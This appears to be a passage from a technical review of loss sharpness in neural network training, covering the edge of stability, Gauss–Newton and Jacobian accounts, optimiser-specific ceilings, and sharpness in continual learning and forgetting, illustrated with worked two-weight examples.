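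At larger learning rates, sharpness stops rising earlier, at 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then stays at or just above 2/η for most or all of the remaining training, a phase that Cohen and colleagues named the edge of stability. With η = 0.01, this level is 200. Soon after the small network's sharpness crossed 200, its weights began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss still fell over the rest of training, unevenly over short stretches but consistently over long ones. The same thing happened in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, under both squared error and cross-entropy, and in a transformer trained on a small language-modelling task.

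Training can stay below the edge of stability, but it is slow. The VGG network would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas it finished in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16.

### Where 2/η comes from

Take a loss with a single weight x and constant curvature a, so that the loss is ½a(x − x*)² and its minimum is at x*. The gradient is a(x − x*), and one step of gradient descent gives

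x_{t+1} − x* = (1 − ηa)(x_t − x*).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. If a is larger than 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

With many weights and a quadratic loss, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately, with that eigenvector's eigenvalue in place of a. The largest eigenvalue therefore determines whether descent is stable. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the two errors by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the error along the steep direction grows by 20 per cent per step.

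The two-weight network from the first section, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 2)², has solutions at (√2, √2), where the Hessian norm is 4, and at (4, 0.5), where it is 16.25. With step size η = 0.15, the stability limit on the Hessian norm is 2/0.15, about 13.3. Near (√2, √2), each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.4, so gradient descent converges there. Near (4, 0.5), the factor is −1.44, so gradient descent moves away unless it starts exactly on the solution.

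When the weights start at (4, 0.51), the product w₁w₂ misses its target by 0.04, then by −0.057, 0.082 and −0.119 over the next three steps. The error grows in size to about 2.5 after 13 steps and then shrinks away, whereas on a quadratic loss the weights would have diverged. Here the weights settle near (3.04, 0.66), where the Hessian norm is 9.7.

The swings stop because they bring the two weights closer in size, and for a given product, more equal weights mean a smaller Hessian norm at the solution. If r is the current error, one step multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²r², whatever the sign of r. Here the imbalance falls from 15.7 to 8.8. But every solution has a Hessian norm of at least 4, so at any learning rate above 0.5, gradient descent has no solution where it can settle.

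### How training stays near the edge

Larger networks have a similar restoring effect, which Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) traced to the third derivatives of the loss in *Self-Stabilization*. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the top eigenvector and y the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the quadratic approximation, each step turns x into −(1 + ηy)x, so the oscillations grow when y is positive and shrink when y is negative.

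That approximation treats the Hessian as fixed. In fact sharpness varies with the weights, and its gradient ∇S enters the next term in the gradient of the loss, which is ½x²∇S. Since x is squared, a swing to either side pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The change in sharpness per step is about

y_{t+1} − y_t ≈ η(α − ½βx_t²),

where α = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent on the loss L raises sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S.

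Suppose η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 10,000. While x is tiny, sharpness rises by 0.5 per step. Once sharpness is 2 above the threshold of 2/η = 200, the swings in x grow by 2 per cent per step. At x = 0.1 they are just large enough to stop the rise, and at x = 0.2 they lower sharpness by 1.5 per step. Sharpness eventually falls below the threshold, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again.

Gradient descent at the edge of stability therefore behaves much as if it were minimising the loss with sharpness constrained to at most 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved a version of this under conditions that include only one Hessian eigenvalue being near 2/η. Cohen and colleagues had found that the next few eigenvalues also rise and level off near 2/η, so the proof can stop applying during long training runs.

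The upward pressure on sharpness persists at the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit. Self-stabilisation doesn't explain this pressure, because the theory assumes that α is positive. *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, a 2026 paper, connects the sign of α to feature learning, meaning changes in what the network's internal units respond to. A fuller explanation requires examining the Hessian's structure.

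### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual

The Hessian is the sum of two matrices. For one training example, let f be the network's outputs, A the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, and c the cost as a function of the outputs. The chain and product rules give

H = Aᵀ(∇²c)A + Σ_k (∂c/∂f_k) ∇²f_k.

The left-hand term is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which contains the curvature of the cost but only first derivatives of the network. The sum on the right, called the residual term, contains the curvature of each network output, weighted by the derivative of the cost with respect to that output. Averaging the per-example Hessians gives the Hessian of the whole loss.

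As the network fits its data, the pushes get weaker and the residual term tends to shrink. For deep linear networks, *Depth, Not Data* (2026) proves that this term's norm decays exponentially under certain assumptions about the data and the initial weights. The same happens in the two-weight network.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Gauss–Newton norm | Residual norm | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
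| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (√2, √2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The Gauss–Newton norm rises throughout. The Hessian norm dips to 1 halfway because the residual term, which dominated at the start, has shrunk but still cancels half of the Gauss–Newton curvature. MacDonald and colleagues confirmed in most of their measurements that the few largest Hessian eigenvalues closely follow those of the Gauss–Newton matrix in larger networks too.

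The Gauss–Newton matrix also provides a link to the input Jacobian. With half-squared error, ∇²c is the identity, so the matrix is AᵀA, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as AAᵀ. For a network with layers 1 to L, and again for one example, that second product is

AAᵀ = Σ_l (J_L ⋯ J_{l+1}) D_l D_lᵀ (J_L ⋯ J_{l+1})ᵀ.

Here D_l is the derivative of layer l's output with respect to its own weights, and each J is the input Jacobian of one layer. A change in layer l's weights changes that layer's output, and each later layer then stretches or shrinks that change. If the later layers are steep, a small change in early weights moves the network's output a long way and the loss curves sharply. For other cost functions, the square root of ∇²c multiplies the sum on both sides.

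J₁ does not appear, because no weights come before the first layer. In the two-weight network, the sum is w₂² + w₁². The w₂² term is the squared Jacobian of the second layer. The w₁² term comes from D₂, since w₁ determines the size of the signal that w₂ multiplies.

### When a steeper function means a sharper loss

MacDonald and colleagues propose that, under certain conditions, growth in a network's input Jacobian causes sharpness to rise, and a fall in sharpness causes the Jacobian to shrink. Fitting different labels at nearby inputs forces the Jacobian to grow, so if their hypothesis is right, fitting such labels also causes progressive sharpening.

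There are three ways the Jacobians can grow without increasing the sum above. The cost function may lose curvature as the outputs change, the derivatives D_l may shrink, or the growth may happen in the first layer, whose Jacobian is missing from the sum.

MacDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing the distance between targets. They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and label smoothing, which replaces part of each target with an equal share for every class. Without smoothing, the targets for two different classes are 1.41 apart. Smoothing of 0.5 reduces this distance to 0.71, and smoothing of 0.75 to 0.35. The Jacobian norm and the sharpness grew less with closer targets, in both networks and at three learning rates.

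In three-layer networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, sharpness grew more slowly with inputs scaled by 0.5 than with inputs scaled by 1 or 1.5. Scaling inputs down moves them closer together, which also makes the Jacobian norm grow faster, so it should have made the loss sharper. MacDonald and colleagues attribute the slower growth to D_l, which depends on the size of the signals entering layer l. Smaller inputs produce smaller signals throughout the network.

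The two-weight network reproduces both results. If its input is s and its target is T, the solution with equal weights has a Lipschitz constant of T/s and a Hessian norm of 2Ts.

| Input s | Target T | Lipschitz constant | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 6 |

Raising the target raises both the Lipschitz constant and the Hessian norm. Shrinking the input doubles the Lipschitz constant but halves the Hessian norm. So whether the two rise together depends on what made the function steeper.

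The sum omits the first layer, which may explain a different exception. MacDonald and colleagues trained four-layer networks to pass through eight points, starting from either a smooth or a rapidly oscillating function. With ReLU units, the smoother fits were also flatter, with an average sharpness of 9,922 compared with 14,211. With Gaussian units, whose response is a bell curve, the smoother fits had a lower Jacobian norm (84 compared with 327) but higher sharpness (18,354 compared with 13,518). The first layers of these smoother Gaussian networks had a weight norm of 0.56, compared with 9.09 in the less smooth ones, so most of the steepness had to come from the later layers, which the sum includes. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the averages are over ten runs and the standard deviations are large.

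The hypothesis also fits what researchers know about when sharpening is strong. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), sharpening increases with data set size and network depth. More data tends to put differently labelled inputs closer together, and a deeper network has more later layers. The effect of width is less consistent, although Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks. MacDonald and colleagues point out that very wide networks behave almost like models that are linear in their weights. Such a model effectively has one trainable layer, so no later-layer Jacobian can raise its sharpness.

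MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is not mathematically rigorous. It is also hard to use for prediction, because any of the three factors can explain a failure after the fact, as happened with the input-scaling test, whose result surprised them. Until someone can predict which factor will dominate, a rise in sharpness is weak evidence about the Jacobian.

### The late drop under cross-entropy

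The loss function's curvature with respect to the network's outputs matters most under cross-entropy. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with this loss, sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, even when the learning rate was low enough to avoid the edge of stability. It dropped because the margins had grown, and the second derivative of cross-entropy is tiny when the network is confident.

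With two classes, doubling the output layer's weights doubles every score and the Lipschitz constant. This raises the later-layer Jacobian terms in the Gauss–Newton matrix by at most a factor of four. But if every example's margin goes from 4 to 8, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin falls 53-fold, from 0.0177 to 0.000335. The Gauss–Newton norm therefore falls at least 13-fold while the function becomes twice as steep.

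*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that sharpness, the top Hessian eigenvalue, tends to zero if the predicted probabilities converge to the correct labels and the network's derivatives stay bounded. MacDonald and colleagues observed sharpness collapsing toward zero in VGG11 over 90 epochs of SGD without label smoothing. With smoothing, the network's output scores stopped growing and sharpness levelled off above zero.

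The measured Jacobian norm also collapsed, because it was taken on the softmax probabilities, which barely respond to changes in extreme scores. The Lipschitz constant could not have collapsed, since the network still separated the classes. The steep regions had become too narrow for the training inputs to fall in them. Anyone tracking the Jacobian of the probabilities late in training could mistake its collapse for a sign that the function had become smoother.

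The same loss can raise sharpness when margins shrink. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) studies a very small network on data that a linear classifier can't separate. It proves that, for certain starting weights and learning rates η, sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. During this rise, the margins move towards zero, where the logistic loss is most curved, and the pattern of active ReLU units stays fixed.

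### The norm of the output layer

*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (Li, Wang and Li, 2022) explains sharpening through a single layer, the output layer. It writes the network as f(x) = a · h(x), where a holds the output layer's weights and h(x) the features that the earlier layers compute. The earlier layers' contribution to the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues contains a as a factor twice, so it should grow roughly with ‖a‖². In the paper's experiments, this contribution was much larger than the output layer's own.

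For squared error with n examples, continuous gradient descent changes the norm at the rate

d‖a‖²/dt = −(4/n) Σ_i (f_i − y_i) f_i,

where f_i is the output for example i and y_i is its label, 1 or −1. Take one example with label 1. If the output is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 and the norm grows. Outputs typically start out closer to zero than the labels, so the norm rises early in training, and sharpness with it.

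The formula also describes how growth turns to shrinkage at the edge of stability. If the output swings between 0.5 and 1.5 around a correct answer of 1, the output layer's growth rate alternates between 1 and −3. The average is −1, so the layer shrinks. This downward push depends on the square of the swing, as it does in self-stabilisation.

Li and colleagues found that the norm and the sharpness moved in the same direction most of the time in linear networks, deep fully connected networks and ResNet18. The two occasionally moved in opposite directions, near the points where the norm changed direction. The theory assumes that they always move in the same direction, and it covers squared error with two classes.

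The output layer's input Jacobian is a, so it is one of the "later layers" in MacDonald and colleagues' sum, and the two accounts are compatible. The output-layer account gives a simple formula for when growth should turn into decline. MacDonald and colleagues' account explains why fitting the labels requires growth, and allows that growth to occur in any layer after the first.

The output norm is a better guide to whether the Hessian norm rises or falls than to how much it changes. On the lopsided path in the two-weight network, from (3.97, 0.1) to (4, 0.5), the output weight grows fivefold, but the Hessian norm grows by only about 2 per cent.

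### Jacobian norm, sharpness and generalisation

If sharpness matters only because it limits the Jacobian, the Jacobian norm should predict performance on new data better than sharpness does. MacDonald and colleagues tested this by measuring the generalisation gap, defined as the absolute difference between training and test loss. They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without batch normalisation, and varied the strength of several regularisation methods.

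The methods were label smoothing, data augmentation, mixup (training on blends of two examples) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point in weight space where the loss is higher. All four reduced the Jacobian norm, at least at low strengths, but only SAM consistently reduced sharpness. The gap generally rose and fell with the Jacobian norm and was often unrelated to sharpness.

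Weight decay is the clearest counterexample to the idea that flat minima generalise better. Without it, ResNet18 reached almost zero training loss and sharpness, but its Jacobian norm and generalisation gap were relatively large. Adding weight decay led to a sharper minimum with a smaller Jacobian norm and gap. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, which limits how steep the layers can become and keeps the logits from growing so large that cross-entropy loses its curvature.

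The evidence for the Jacobian norm has exceptions too. At the highest learning rate, larger batches lowered the Jacobian norm of ResNet18 but widened its gap. MacDonald and colleagues suspect that the Jacobian varied more between training inputs in these runs, so the sampled norm underestimated the Lipschitz constant. They didn't measure this variation. The size of the scores affects any gap measured in loss, so it may also explain part of the Jacobian's advantage.

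### How the optimiser sets the ceiling

Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, changes the stability threshold. For gradient descent with momentum β on a quadratic, Cohen and colleagues derived a limit of (2 + 2β)/η for the standard (Polyak) form and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov's variant. In their experiments, sharpness rose to the predicted level and stayed there in both cases. The table gives the levels for β = 0.9.

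| Optimiser | Quantity that levels off | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | sharpness | 2/η |
| With Polyak momentum | sharpness | 3.8/η |
| With Nesterov momentum | sharpness | 1.36/η |
| Adam | preconditioned sharpness | 38/η |
| Muon without momentum | normalised generalised sharpness | 2/η |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the same network trained on the same data could end with a sharpness of about 200, 380 or 136, depending only on the form of momentum. Kalra and colleagues showed that weight decay of strength γ lowers the limit for plain gradient descent to 2/η − γ. This shift is negligible at typical values, so weight decay affects the final Hessian norm mainly by changing the weights and scores.

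Adam's ceiling applies to the Hessian after rescaling by the optimiser's divisors. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2022) found that this preconditioned sharpness typically settles at 38/η in full-batch training, with similar effects in large batches. The ordinary Hessian norm therefore depends on the divisors as well as on η. With a single weight and η = 0.001, preconditioned sharpness can reach 38,000. If the divisor is 0.01, that corresponds to an ordinary curvature of 380. If gradients become ten times smaller and the divisor shrinks with them to 0.001, the ceiling on ordinary curvature falls to 38.

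Most large training runs vary the learning rate. In a GPT-style model trained with Adam and weight decay, Kalra and colleagues found that preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, held steady at the threshold while it was constant, and rose again when it decayed. A late rise in curvature may therefore reflect the schedule as much as the data. Kalra and colleagues also found progressive sharpening in the published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

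Small batches usually lower sharpness, and larger learning rates also steer SGD towards flatter regions, though sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value. Based on the self-stabilisation formula, small batches may lower sharpness because their noise keeps the weights swinging even when sharpness is below 2/η, and these swings reduce sharpness just as swings caused by instability do. Damian and colleagues note that earlier analyses of SGD used the same third-order effect, with noise rather than instability causing the swings. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Yao and colleagues trained, the top eigenvalue of the training-loss Hessian was 125 times higher with batches of 2,048 than with batches of 16.

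The choice of training examples can also affect how sharpness changes during training. In adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the loss, sharpness first rises and then oscillates while generally declining, according to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026). The paper measures the sharpness of the adversarial loss, so its values are not directly comparable with sharpness on unaltered images.

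### Muon and language models

The ceiling is harder to interpret under Muon. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues reported language-model experiments in which normalised generalised sharpness approached 2/η, while the curvature along the actual step stayed near a much lower threshold, at which the expected loss neither rises nor falls. For gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, this threshold coincides with the stability limit, but under Muon the two differ.

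They found the separation at four learning rates, from 0.02 to 0.12, in models with 130 million parameters. In models with 1 billion parameters, the curvature along the step also followed its threshold at three batch sizes. With momentum added to the smaller model, this curvature generally stayed near its threshold, but successive steps pointed in similar directions instead of slightly opposed ones.

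To test whether the learning rate controls this balance, Chen and colleagues took a 130-million-parameter model partway through training at a rate of 0.04 and continued it in separate runs at 0.02 and 0.08. Immediately after the change, the curvature was 50 per cent below its new threshold in the 0.02 run and 88 per cent above it in the 0.08 run. After 1,000 more steps, the curvature differed from the threshold by 9 per cent in the 0.02 run and 0.3 per cent in the 0.08 run. The 0.08 run ended with the lower validation loss once the learning rate had decayed, although its steps had at first tended to raise the loss.

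Neither threshold directly caps the ordinary Hessian norm, because both curvature measures divide by the size of the gradient. The theory also assumes exact Muon steps without momentum, while the language-model runs used approximate steps and trained some weights with a version of Adam. Not every run reaches an edge of stability. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yuhang Cai and others that found signs of one in language-model pretraining with both SGD and Adam, but not in every case.

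### Reading a final Hessian norm

The final Hessian norm depends partly on the optimiser's settings. Cohen and colleagues found that, in many networks, runs with different learning rates followed nearly the same path when they plotted sharpness against the number of steps times the learning rate η. Each run left the path when it reached the limit set by its learning rate. The network and the data determine how far sharpness would climb without that limit.

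For the VGG network, that climb would take the curvature to 2,227.6, but the ceiling at a learning rate of 0.16 is 12.5. A harder task with a potential peak of 5,000 would have the same ceiling, so if both runs end at the edge, their final curvature doesn't show which task is harder. When a run ends below the edge, the final curvature reveals more about the task, although under cross-entropy it may also have fallen because the network has become confident.

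Comparing Hessian norms across networks or stages of training therefore requires the same loss, optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Even then, a plateau in the Hessian norm is weak evidence about how sensitive the function is to its input. Training at the edge of stability somewhat restrains the Jacobian's growth, but MacDonald and colleagues point out that the Jacobian need not level off when sharpness does. The Hessian norm can stay close to 2/η while the first layer becomes steeper, or while the features shrink and later layers grow.

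## Growth across successive tasks and training stages

A network keeps its weights when it moves to a new task, so it starts with the curvature and steepness it built up on the old one. Researchers usually test for loss of plasticity by training a network on a series of equally difficult tasks, with a fixed number of steps for each. If the final loss rises from task to task, the network has lost plasticity. Catastrophic forgetting is different: training on a new task severely degrades performance on an old one. Growing curvature could contribute to both problems.

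### Sharpening on tasks the network has not seen

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues asked whether training sharpens the loss only for the current task or also for new ones. They turned digit recognition into a small reinforcement-learning problem. The network receives an MNIST digit and predicts how much reward each of ten guesses will eventually bring, with a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. Part of its training target comes from an older copy of its weights, which they refresh every 5,000 steps, so the target keeps changing while the images stay the same.

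As a control, they took a second network with the same initial weights. Each time the trained network took a step, they moved the control's weights the same distance in a random direction. They then measured the Hessian of both networks on a probe task in which the network must shift its current outputs by random amounts.

The Hessian norm rose in both the trained network and the control, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster in the trained network. Only the trained network developed interference between examples, where a step that lowers the loss on one input raises it on another.

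The probe task is useful because it removes the labels from the measurement. The random shifts average to zero, so the residual term of the Hessian mostly cancels and the Gauss–Newton matrix remains. With squared error, that matrix depends on the weights and inputs but not on the targets. In the two-weight network from the first section, its norm is w₁² + w₂². Training raises this norm from 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) to 4 at (√2, √2), and training on any new target for the same input starts from that higher value.

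The two-weight network also suggests why the control sharpened. A random step of length s increases w₁² + w₂² by s² on average. This growth is slow because random steps mostly cancel. After 10,000 random steps of length 0.001, the weights are typically 0.1 from where they started, whereas steps in a single direction would move them 10.

Greater sharpness on a probe task doesn't show that sharpness causes loss of plasticity. Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents on variants of the problem, using MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They regularly paused training and measured how well a copy of each network could fit ten random functions in 2,000 steps. Four popular explanations failed this test: weight size, weight matrix rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units. Each correlated positively with plasticity in some settings and negatively in others.

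The Hessian norm was not among the four quantities, and the case for it is based on the shape of the learning curves. On the random functions, the loss of networks from later checkpoints fell more slowly and erratically, as one would expect if the steps were too large for the curvature. It did not get stuck at a higher level.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, was one of the best remedies, and in a convolutional network it also prevented a rise in sharpness. Lyle and colleagues then added it to a standard agent on 57 Atari games, and scores improved across the benchmark. But they found no obvious relationship between the agent's performance and the Hessian spectra, which they compared using one run of each game. The evidence that curvature matters is therefore stronger for the small problems than for the large ones.

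A change of task can also destabilise training through the optimiser alone. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST digits, then drew new labels and continued training. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverged and most of the ReLU units stopped responding. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. By default, the first average covers about ten steps and the second about 1,000. If a weight's gradient jumps from nearly 0 to 1 and stays there, then after 12 steps the first average has reached 0.72 but the divisor has reached only 0.11, so the step is 6.6 times its usual length.

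Shortening the second average to about ten steps and adding a small constant to it solved the problem. Researchers need to rule out this effect before attributing failures at task boundaries to curvature.

### Layer norms that grow from task to task

Weight matrices also grow over a series of tasks. In *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet18 to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and tiny-ImageNet. Each of the 30 tasks used new labels and lasted 20 epochs. Without regularisation, the average spectral norm of the layers rose from task to task while the network became worse at memorising. Its hidden activations also changed less and less between the start of one task and the start of the next.

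Earlier studies found that the overall size of a network's weights grows roughly as the square root of training time. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that if a layer's weights grow this way, its spectral norm must eventually grow at least as fast, because a matrix of fixed rank can't become large without a large singular value. Quadrupling the training time would then double each layer's spectral norm. In a network with 18 such layers, the product of the norms would rise by a factor of 2¹⁸, or about 260,000.

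Their remedy is a penalty that holds each layer's spectral norm near 1, roughly its value in a well-initialised network. For each weight matrix W with largest singular value σ₁, and bias vector b, the penalty is

(σ₁(W)² − 1)² + ‖b‖⁴.

The weight part of the penalty is 0 at σ₁ = 1, 9 at σ₁ = 2 and 9,801 at σ₁ = 10. At the strength used on most data sets, 0.0001, it adds almost nothing to the loss at σ₁ = 2 and about 1 at σ₁ = 10. A layer's norm can therefore move some way from its initial value with little penalty, but not far. One round of power iteration per step is enough to estimate σ₁. The penalty does not include the smallest singular values because they hardly changed during training.

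Spectral regularisation was among the best methods in nearly all of their comparisons, which covered ResNet18 and a vision transformer, several data sets and several ways of changing the task. It was also less sensitive than the other methods to the strength of the penalty. Another group (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) later found, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, that it preserved plasticity on three of four benchmarks but failed on a version of CIFAR-100 that adds five classes at a time. It also roughly doubled the training time.

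The penalty does not hold the network's Lipschitz constant near 1. For a convolutional layer, σ₁ can be smaller than the layer's norm, although Lewandowski and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. They compute it from a matrix that lists each filter's weights in one row. A 3 × 3 filter with all nine weights equal to 1/3 gives σ₁ = 1, but on an image of constant brightness it triples every pixel value away from the edges, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is about 3. ResNet18 also has residual connections, which can raise a block's constant further.

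The success of the penalty also does not prove that steep layers cause loss of plasticity, because a penalty on σ₁ affects gradient diversity, the Lipschitz constant and the Hessian at once. Lewandowski and colleagues mainly explain the penalty's success through gradient diversity. If one singular value of a layer is much larger than the rest, the gradients for different examples tend to point in similar directions, and it is hard to change the network's response to one input without changing its response to others.

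### The wrong L in a step-size argument

An appendix to the same paper also argues that if the Lipschitz constant of every layer grows, the constant of the whole network must grow too. It cites the rule that gradient descent on a convex problem converges only if the step size is below 2/L, and takes L to be the network's Lipschitz constant. On this reasoning, any fixed step size would eventually be too large if the constant kept growing.

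Neither step is valid. Growth in every layer raises the product bound but need not raise the Lipschitz constant. The earlier example with W₁ = diag(3, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 3) had a product bound of 9 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.3. Changing the matrices to diag(6, 0.05) and diag(0.05, 6) doubles both norms and raises the product bound to 36, but the Lipschitz constant stays at 0.3.

The L in the step-size rule is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, so it measures curvature. The two-weight network shows how much the two versions of the rule can differ. In each row of the table, the weights fit a target of 2 exactly.

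| Input | Weights | Lipschitz constant | Limit if L is the Lipschitz constant | Hessian norm | Actual limit near the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (√2, √2) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (4, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 16.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the mistaken rule allows step sizes that make training unstable, and in the last row it forbids step sizes that work. The experiments on spectral regularisation don't depend on this argument, but they can't support it either.

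### Why a new task can start from a sharper point

Weights that grew while fitting old tasks can make the loss on a new task sharper from the first step, because steep later layers tend to enlarge the Gauss–Newton matrix whatever the target.

Lewandowski and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes the same outputs for any positive value of a constant c, although the norm of its first weight matrix is c + 1/c. For one of its two inputs, the network reduces to a chain of two weights, c and 1/c, with an output of 1. Suppose the target for that input changes from 1 to 0. With half-squared error, the Hessian norm at the start of the new task is 3 if c = 1 and about 100 if c = 10. Both networks solved the old task perfectly, but near the starting point, a learning rate of 0.1 is comfortably stable for c = 1 and five times too large for c = 10. In their experiment, training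 on a changed target was more stable when the weight matrix had a smaller norm.

Under cross-entropy, the rise in sharpness may come shortly after the change of task. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of either class, so it doesn't depend on which label is correct. If the network finishes the old task with a margin of 8, this curvature is 0.0003. Swapping the labels raises the loss from almost 0 to 8 but leaves the curvature unchanged. To learn the new label, the network has to move the margin through zero, where the curvature is 0.25, about 750 times higher. A newly initialised network also starts near zero margin, but its layers are usually less steep, so a trained network that keeps its steep layers has a larger Gauss–Newton matrix when its margin crosses zero.

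In networks with normalisation layers, growing weights can reduce curvature instead. Where normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the size of its weights, doubling the weights cuts the curvature of the loss with respect to them to a quarter, so gradient descent needs a learning rate four times as large to make the same progress. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that a decline in the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate adjusted for the size of the weights, makes networks slow to replace old features.

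In one CIFAR-10 experiment, convolutional networks trained for 70 epochs on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images, then for another 70 epochs on all of them. Networks that start on part of the data usually end with lower test accuracy than networks trained on all of it from the beginning. Holding the size of the weights fixed and raising the learning rate again for the second phase removed this gap.

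Raising the learning rate helped, but it should have made matters worse if the main problem in these networks were that curvature had grown too large for the learning rate, as the sharpness account would suggest. However, the experiment measured performance on new images, while most of the other studies here measured how well a network fits its training data. Curvature could matter more for one than for the other.

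### How much a network forgets

Sharpness also enters an estimate of forgetting. Let θ be the weights at the end of the old task and Δ the amount by which training on the new task moves them. The old task's loss then becomes

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · Δ + ½ Δ · HΔ,

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the old loss at θ. If old training ended near a minimum, g is close to zero and the middle term drops out. The last term is largest when Δ points along the top eigenvector, which gives

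rise in the old loss ≲ ½ · sharpness · ‖Δ‖².

At a sharpness of 200, moving the weights by 0.1 can raise the old loss by up to about 1, and moving them by 0.01 can raise it by up to about 0.01.

The estimate is a worst case. If the weights move in a random direction, the expected increase in loss depends on the average eigenvalue instead of the largest. For example, if a network has a million weights and its eigenvalues add up to 2,000, the average is 0.002, and a random movement of length 0.1 raises the old loss by only 0.00001 on average. High sharpness leads to severe forgetting only if the new task moves the weights along the steep directions.

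The distance the weights move can also depend on the sharpness. Suppose the two-weight network has learned a target of 2 and then trains on a target of 3 with very small steps.

| Weights after the old task | Sharpness | Distance moved | Estimated rise in old loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (√2, √2) | 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0.5) | 16.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The sharper and flatter networks forget the same amount, because both compute 2x before retraining and 3x afterwards, and the loss depends only on the function. The sharper network's weights move a shorter distance to produce the same change in the function. Sharpness therefore predicts forgetting for a given distance in weight space, and comparing forgetting between two networks requires knowing how far each one's weights move.

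The formula is only approximate. In the first row, the actual rise exceeds the estimate because the old loss becomes more sharply curved between the old and new weights. Using the largest sharpness on the straight line between them would give an upper bound, provided the gradient is exactly zero at the old weights.

### Disappearing directions of curvature

Some researchers attribute loss of plasticity to too little curvature rather than too much. Gradient descent makes little progress in directions where the loss is flat, so a network whose Hessian has only a few sizeable eigenvalues can learn in only a few directions.

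Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, first looked for a counterexample to the existing explanations. They trained small networks on 1,280 MNIST digits, shuffling the labels every 200 epochs, and varied only the activation function between networks. Networks with ReLU units, or leaky ReLU units that let a small signal through when off, lost plasticity, but tanh and linear networks did not. None of the earlier explanations matched this pattern. For example, the weight updates grew in the leaky ReLU networks even as they stopped learning, and the rank of the features fell in the tanh networks although they learned as well as before.

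They then measured the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of each task, which is the smallest number of eigenvalues, in order of absolute size, that make up 99 per cent of the total. They used four benchmarks: MNIST with shuffled pixels, MNIST with random labels, CIFAR-10 with random labels, and a sequence of 500 two-class problems from ImageNet. The effective rank tended to fall as the networks lost plasticity. Regularisers that preserved plasticity also preserved the rank, even though the researchers measured it on the loss without the regularisation term.

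Effective rank can fall even when no direction of curvature has disappeared. A Hessian with 100 eigenvalues equal to 1 has an effective rank of 99. If one eigenvalue grows to 10,000 and the other 99 stay at 1, the large one makes up 99.02 per cent of the total, so the effective rank drops to 1, although the curvature in the other 99 directions hasn't changed. Rising sharpness can therefore cause the fall in effective rank that is taken as evidence for the rival account.

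The measurement is also indirect. Lewandowski and colleagues estimated the Hessian's rank from the gradients of individual examples because the full matrix was too large. On a problem small enough to calculate the rank exactly, the estimate was accurate for the first few tasks and less accurate later, though it still followed the overall trend. Using the same approximation to estimate the size of the eigenvalues would be riskier. Right after the labels change, a confident network produces large gradients on the examples it now gets wrong, but the cross-entropy loss has little curvature there.

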